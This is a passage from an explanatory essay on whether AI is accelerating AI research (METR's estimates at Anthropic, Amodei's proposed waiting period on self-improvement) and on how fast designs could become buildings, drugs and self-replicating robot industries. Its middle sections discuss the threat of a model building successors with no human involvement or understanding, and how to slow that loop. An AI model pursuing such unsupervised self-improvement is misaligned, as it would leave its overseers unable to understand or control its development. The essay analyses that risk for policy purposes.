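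Choosing what to try next is harder to automate than coding, and Claude's lead over people is smaller there. Anthropic took difficult points in real research sessions and compared the next step Claude suggested with the one a human researcher took. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

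A controlled experiment gives a better idea of speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The time limit applied to active human work, so the result is less informative about time spent waiting for a computer. The experiment also compares two AI models, so it measures how much the newer one added on this task but not how much the older one already helped.

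### Twice the earlier pace

If AI is speeding up research, AI models should be improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested this over eleven weeks inside the company, partly using an index that combines scores from many tests of ability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

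The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and a company can improve its models more easily on these than on messy real work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors.

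Still, the result surprised people who had followed the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but the unreleased models make that harder to believe.

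METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why this would mean researchers are working much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on both its software and the computing power used to train it. If software accounted for 60 per cent of past progress and training computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

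She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of that factor, to between four and nine times its old level. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the necessary gain at about tenfold, though she stresses the uncertainty. Anthropic staff have informally estimated their own gain at about twelvefold. On this reasoning, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because each improvement takes more work than the last.

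Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing for experiments, which would also speed up progress. If labour and experimental computing rise by the same factor, then under Greenblatt's formula 45 per cent of the acceleration comes from the computing. Allowing for this, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing for training did not explain the acceleration, but computing for experiments is separate.

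AI arguably still deserves the credit if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, but that does not help much in predicting whether the acceleration will continue. A company can run more copies of an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips, but a factory has to make the chips first.

The figures show that progress has sped up, but not yet that it will keep doing so. If AI doubled the pace of progress once and then had no further effect, doublings that used to take 12 months would take six from then on. If r were 2 and chips were not a limit, successive doublings would take 12 months, then 8.5, then 6.0, then 4.2. One year of faster progress fits either pattern, and so does The Next Web's report that the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

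Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted much of the supporting analysis. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. The warning deserves attention, but the extrapolation assumes compounding, which the data cannot yet show.

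### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company would meet it if progress ran twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI doing AI research was a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

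Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for limits on this kind of acceleration. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

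Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case of AI use in AI research, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. He does not want to ban all use of AI in AI research, since companies have long used models to filter data and speed up calculations. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his description of the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods slow a nuclear reactor by absorbing neutrons.

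The proposal makes sense only if AI contributes substantially to AI research. Suppose a company has to use its old model for 60 days while a new one that does research twice as fast sits idle. The new model could have done that work in 30 days, so the company loses 30 days. If the new model were only 10 per cent faster, the company would lose about five and a half days, and if it were no faster, the company would lose none. The wait therefore slows a company most when each new model greatly speeds up research, which is when Amodei thinks slowing down matters most.

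How long this would delay AI progress depends on how the loop behaves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that waiting the full 60 to 90 days would delay the complete automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock use the same forecasting model, from Lifland's AI Futures Project, and find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. These delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates his proposal would not provide that much time.

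Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that reaching a critical level of ability will take six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days of delay, even if the company did no useful research during them.

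Extra time also helps only if people use it to make AI safer. KSL reports that in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The company counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally, so that figure is conservative.

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would rather stop AI research and development while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland also favours capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Tadepalli's analysis also supports a cap. If experiments are the bottleneck, a cap would slow research whichever model a company used.

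## How fast plans become physical things

An AI that improves quickly can produce designs quickly. Premise 5 is that those designs then become factories, machines and medicines at about the same pace. A few buildings have gone up in days, which makes the premise look easy to accept.

### Towers in five days, hospitals in ten

In January 2024 the Chinese company Broad Group put up a 26-storey block of flats in Xiangyin, Hunan, in five days. *Chinese company erects 26-story building in five days in Hunan* (Zou, 2024) describes how a factory makes 12-metre steel units with wiring and ducts already inside, and crews on site stack them and connect the power and water. More than two weeks after the last unit went up, the company was still furnishing the flats.

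The five days also exclude the time spent on design. According to the Modular Building Institute's *26 Stories in 5 Days* (2024), the tower belongs to the sixteenth generation of a system that Broad began developing nearly 15 years earlier, after a 2008 earthquake near its parent company.

BD+C's *Asia's modular miracle* gives figures for almost the whole construction project of an older tower by the same group, the 57-storey Mini Sky City in Changsha.

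| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Making 2,736 modules in the factory | 4½ months |
| Building the foundations | 5 months |
| Preparing the site and bringing in cranes | 30 days |
| Assembling the tower | 19 working days |
| Fitting lighting and interiors | 4 months |

If the factory made the modules while other crews built the foundations, the stages add up to about 11 months. The company puts a conventional tower of that size at two years, so prefabrication roughly halved the time. But work stopped for a year partway through the assembly because the company wanted 97 storeys and the site was 15 kilometres from an airport, and that delay cancelled nearly all of the saving. In 2012 Broad broke ground on a more ambitious tower, 838 metres tall, and promised to top it out in eight months. According to Global Construction Review, Broad never got the necessary approvals and never built the tower.

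The hospitals built in Wuhan in 2020 show how much faster construction can go when builders do not have to wait for approvals. According to ENR's *Ultrafast-Track Wuhan Hospitals Accept First Patients, But More Beds Needed*, builders started the 1,000-bed Huoshenshan hospital on 23 January and finished it on 2 February, on a site whose height varied by ten metres. The contractor found more than 1,000 managers and 4,000 workers during a national holiday. The authorities took 1,400 workers from five other building projects in the city to start levelling the ground. The contractor bought room units from whichever manufacturers had them in stock. Many of the main firms were state-owned, so they could skip most of the usual permits and contract negotiations.

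The builders also had drawings of Xiaotangshan, a hospital that Beijing used during the SARS outbreak of 2003, and they revised their design as they built (Zhu, Wang and Li, 2023, *Strategic management and risk control of emergency hospital construction*).

Part of the speed came from the number of workers, since 4,000 people working for ten days do as much as 200 people working for 200 days. The speed still surprised specialists. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Sharp schedule compression in urgent emergency construction projects* that most earlier research had held that nobody could realistically cut a building schedule by more than a quarter. They credit extra labour, prefabrication and overlapping stages, and concede that cost and quality suffered. Wuhan's other new hospital, Leishenshan, took 12 days to build and closed after 67 days, according to *The health and economic impact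 of constructing temporary field hospitals*.

Natural selection should also be compared with the design of a building rather than its assembly. Selection produced the design of the placenta, which corresponds to the 15 years of development behind the Xiangyin tower. The tower's five days of assembly correspond to the growth of an embryo. A mouse grows from a fertilised egg in about 20 days, roughly as long as Mini Sky City took to assemble, but the mouse also forms its organs in that time, while the building's parts were made beforehand.

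### Clock rates and thinking speed

Much of the time between an idea and a finished thing goes into planning, which AI may do very fast. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest nerve cells fire about a hundred times a second. They write that an AI on current hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it took a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one nerve impulse, though they don't mean the thousand as a prediction.

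This comparison is flawed because a chip does almost nothing useful in one tick of its clock. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works through the delays on the chips that AI companies were using in early 2024. A tick lasts about a billionth of a second. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100. A typical language model had about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to happen in order. Two hundred multiplications of 100 microseconds take 20 milliseconds, which allows about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. The model can serve many users at once, but it can't start a user's next token until it has finished the previous one.

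Adding chips helps only up to a point. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, shows that there is a best number of chips for speed even if money is no object. In a simplified version of the model, a network of N chips takes

time per token ≈ 8 microseconds × L × (√N − 1) + R/N

where L is the number of layers and R is the time one chip would need to read the whole model from its memory. Splitting the model among more chips shrinks the second term. But the chips must pool their results four times in every layer, and the more chips there are, the longer that takes. A model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers has an R of about 42 milliseconds on Nvidia's H100 chip. Four chips then produce about 90 tokens a second, 26 chips about 236, and 100 chips only about 162. Better networks would raise the peak, but on this hardware nobody could buy a 10,000-fold speed-up.

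Speeds in 2026 are in the same range. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens a second for the August release of that large Chinese model. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 59 words a second, or 23 times as fast as people talk.

Reasoning models also take time to work. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* for November 2026, the top model, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, took 41.5 minutes per test task and more than three minutes to begin an answer. The fastest entry in the same site's *Comparison of Models*, a small OpenAI model on a low setting, took 0.6 minutes. If a skilled person would need an eight-hour day for one of the 41-minute tasks, the model is about 12 times as fast.

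None of this is a law of nature. *LLMs can be faster*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, warns against judging how fast a human-level AI could run from the speed of a chatbot's output, since circuits switch far faster than nerve cells. A commenter on the clock-speed post, who works on AI hardware, estimated that chips with a separate circuit for every connection in a model could run it at least a million times faster than a brain, using some 300,000 times as much silicon. The post's writer replied that a chip big enough for a brain-sized model would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so such a chip could not stay synchronised at more than about 300,000 cycles a second. The commenter answered that designers would use thousands of small chips linked by optical fibre. He also thought nobody would build such a system, because slower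 shared hardware earns much more money.

Vinge's prisoner thought a million times faster than the people outside the house. Today's models are roughly 10 to 20 times faster than a person on work they can do, and companies can run many thousands of copies at once. Twenty days of thought per day is still a large advantage, but it is not yet enough to make an AI spend nearly all its time waiting for the physical world.

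### The part that stays slow

Suppose that a fraction p of a job's time goes on steps that AI can speed up, and that AI does those steps k times as fast. Then

speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page on their website. The trip takes three hours, two on horseback and one picking out food. A car is ten times faster than the horse, so p is two-thirds, k is 10, and the speedup is 1/(1/3 + 1/15), or 2.5. Travel shrinks to 12 minutes and the whole trip to an hour and 12 minutes. A car a thousand times faster than the horse would raise the speedup only to 2.99, and no vehicle could raise it above 3, because picking out the food still takes an hour.

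The formula explains why the tower was only a modest success. Even if Broad had assembled Mini Sky City instantly, the foundations, site work and interiors would still have taken ten months.

It also shows that the way to ease a bottleneck is to raise p. Once k is large, making the fast steps faster achieves little, and the gains come from moving slow steps into the fast group. The economists Jones and Tonetti find this pattern in US history. They calculated that private businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving at their actual rate but had never taken over any task they were not already doing in 1950.

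### Thinking in place of testing

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds running a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they think physical testing will take less time, because a good reasoner can change what needs testing. Existing data may already contain the answer, or a simulation may be enough, as when engineers train robots entirely in software. A quick, unreliable test repeated many times may be as good as a slow, reliable one. An experimenter can also run many tests at once and untangle the results afterwards, which suits a mind that can do the extra analysis quickly. Instead of ordering a hundred drugs from a laboratory, an AI might order one bacterium with the genes to make all of them. If ten guesses remain, it might build a device that works whichever one is right.

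Engineers already behave a little like this. They often release unfinished software and fix it later, because trying a new version takes little time or money. But they spend years planning a space probe and give it instruments that operators can redirect from Earth, because they can't easily launch another one to test an idea.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take 15 years. It finished two years early, with most of the genome mapped in the final two years. Over the whole project, that is a speedup of only 1.15 times. But if more than half the mapping happened in the last two years, the pace in those years was at least five and a half times the earlier average. The researchers reached that pace after 11 years of improving their equipment.

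Their favourite example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They write that scientists waited eight years for new data to test it, which came from the solar eclipse of 1919, but that careful thinkers did not need to wait because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The wait was eight years only if counted from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how far the Sun should bend starlight. His figure was half the correct one, and he corrected it in 1915 by improving the theory, before anyone had measured the bending. This history supports their argument better than their own account does.

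This sort of reasoning works better in physics than it does for the human body, because a few physical equations cover an enormous number of cases. As with the wheel with four weights, someone can rule out most possibilities without trying them.

Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that the drug had entered a Phase 3 trial, usually the last large trial before approval, on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so most patients would have to wait until 2029 or 2030 however quickly AI had done the earlier work.

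Some of the ideas on Yudkowsky and Soares's list would help. Several drugs can share one placebo group. Recruiting at more hospitals fills a trial sooner, but it does not make the disease progress faster, and trials of such drugs usually follow each patient for about a year to see whether the lungs decline. A blood test that predicted the decline a month into the trial would save most of that year, but researchers would first have to follow patients for a year to show that the test works. Simulating the patients would need a far better model of the human body than any that exists, and building one would probably take a lot of experiments too.

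Rules and money account for part of the delay, as they did in construction. In 2020 the makers of Covid vaccines overlapped their trials and started production before they had results, and the first people got vaccines through ordinary health services within a year of the virus's genome becoming public. That was several times faster than usual, but it still took months rather than days.

Suppose a drug takes 12 years, four to find and eight to test. Making the search a hundred times faster cuts the total to about eight years, a speedup of 1.5. Halving the testing time as well cuts it to about four years, a speedup of 3. An AI that made the search a million times faster, instead of a hundred, would then save only about two more weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that intelligence can shorten tests, but nobody has shown that it can speed up a trial like rentosertib's nearly as much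 as it speeds up the search.

### Robots that build robots

Many writers expect industry to speed up more than medicine, because building things has no fixed waiting time like that of a clinical trial. The key step is a loop in which robots build factories that build more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how fast this loop could run.

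The first gains in physical output would not require robots. AI could coach manual workers by watching them through phone cameras, run firms as well as the best ones are run now, and take over office work so that office workers could move to manual jobs. Forethought estimates that these changes would multiply physical output by 2, 3 and 2 respectively, for a total of about ten times today's level. That seems high, because a doubled workforce would also need twice as many machines.

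Forethought then uses two methods to estimate how long a stock of capable robots would take to double with today's physical technology. One starts from factories. US manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, so if all their output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

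The other estimate starts from a robot that costs 100,000 dollars. An American manual worker earns about 40,000 dollars a year. The robot works day and night and is more productive per hour, so its labour is worth six times as much, or 240,000 dollars a year. At that rate it earns back its cost in five months. But new robots need new factories, which take one to two years to build and are expensive to build faster, so the payback time rises to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human planners and engineers shortens it to about a year.

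Both estimates are rough. The main text gives "on the order of a year", and the appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, while the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

Robots should also get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Forethought expects, based on other industries, that the stock of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. With a middle value of three and an initial doubling time of a year, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. After about six years, the stock has doubled 18 times, from 100,000 robots to 26 billion, and the doubling time is under a week. If the growth rate doubles only after every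 five doublings of the stock, reaching the same speed takes nearly ten years and 30 doublings, which makes about 100 trillion robots. Forethought estimates that 5 per cent of the Earth's sunlight could power about that many, so in this slower case robots would run out of energy at about the time their doubling time fell to days.

Forethought uses animals to check whether such speeds are possible. Fruit flies have brains, and in good conditions their numbers can double in days. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, need about six weeks.

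Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that flies prove complicated things can double quickly, but calls the comparison weak evidence about AI. Nobody knows whether the comparison holds, and choosing a different animal can change the result. A more specific reason for doubt is that a rat grows and reproduces by eating food that other organisms have already made, while a robot industry would have to do things unlike anything animals do, such as mining ore, smelting it and making computer chips.

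Epoch AI would prefer people to choose one technology, state what the AI can do, and work out the engineering. This method has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it picked examples that suit its case. It names only one person who has publicly done such work for AI, the physicist Damon Binder.

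### What every industry buys from the others

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output went into making more machines. If equipment worth 100 units makes 70 new units a year, after replacing what wears out, and the new units go straight to work, the stock doubles in about a year. Industries depend on one another, as steelworks need electricity and power stations need steel, so Binder has to find the mix of industries that grows fastest together.

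*The AI industrial explosion* also gives a doubling time of about a year. Part 1 gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year if factories run almost continuously, or a doubling time of under 11 months. But new factories take time to build, and equipment bought for a factory earns nothing until the factory is finished. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, which is close to the fastest now possible, and most factories take one to two years. Part 3 includes a separate delay for each industry and gives a growth rate of 0.68 a year, or a doubling time of just over a year.

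The result is so fast mainly because today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. More factories would be of little use now because nobody would be available to staff them. Robots remove that limit, and they are cheap compared with the machinery they operate. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers. Binder finds that, from today's mix, total output would take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation about four years. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double about every two years at today's costs. Reinvesting only half the output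 would lengthen the doubling time from 12 months to 20.

Computer chips may be a tighter limit than these averages suggest. In the comments on part 1, readers argued that factories for the most advanced chips are so complex and slow to build that extra money might not speed up construction much. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment involved and that the industry could start with more factories to make up for long delays. He added that he had not looked into it in detail.

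An economy that runs on solar panels has to spend energy on making more of them. Today's panels take about a year to return that energy, so the power supply cannot double in less than about eight months, even if nothing else slows it down. If panels returned the energy in ten days, the limit would fall to a week. According to Epoch AI, Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in a matter of weeks. Today's panels take so long partly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. A thin film meant to last one year uses far less material, and one year is long enough if the whole supply doubles every month.

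This is much closer to the actual engineering than the fruit fly comparison, and it makes doubling in weeks look physically possible for energy. It does not make doubling that fast look possible for a whole economy, because robots and chips take many more stages to make than plastic film.

### Slow adoption

These calculations show how fast an automated economy could grow if people chose to build one. A forum post introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, praised Binder's analyses for showing that an industrial explosion is possible, but said they reveal very little about whether it is likely.

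In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and people and organisations adopting those products. They think methods can advance very fast while adoption takes decades, because firms have to reorganise, staff have to learn, and regulators have to be satisfied that the products are safe. Their main precedent is electricity. For decades, factory owners gained little from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came once they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and stood where the work needed it.

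Binder answers that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. He thinks firms would take on capable AI systems more like skilled employees than like railways. A firm has to reorganise less for a worker who can read the manual and ask questions than for a new kind of engine. Binder points out that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet. The precedent of electricity may also be less discouraging than it looks, because the delay came largely from old buildings. A company building an automated factory on an empty site has no old layout to work around.

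Some tasks may resist automation for a long time. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could do that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That holds only if the freed workers can do the remaining task, and accountants, for example, would not be much help repairing the machines that make advanced chips.

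One reader of part 1 asked who would want all this output, since nobody buys a car every other day. Others answered that factories can sell to each other and that an arms race has no natural limit. Ordinary demand would probably also last for a while. By Binder's figure, giving everyone alive the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings.

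Governments could also ban the robots. Binder doubts that such bans would last, because a country or state that kept one would see its neighbours grow rich and well armed. Broad's 838-metre tower shows that officials can stop a project whatever the builder promises, but in that case they faced no pressure from a rival power. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), an earlier review, considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

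Binder treats a few years of slow adoption as "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether the necessary AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. He is right about forecasting the date, but those years matter a great deal to people trying to keep control of events, since the waiting period Amodei proposes would give them only a few months.
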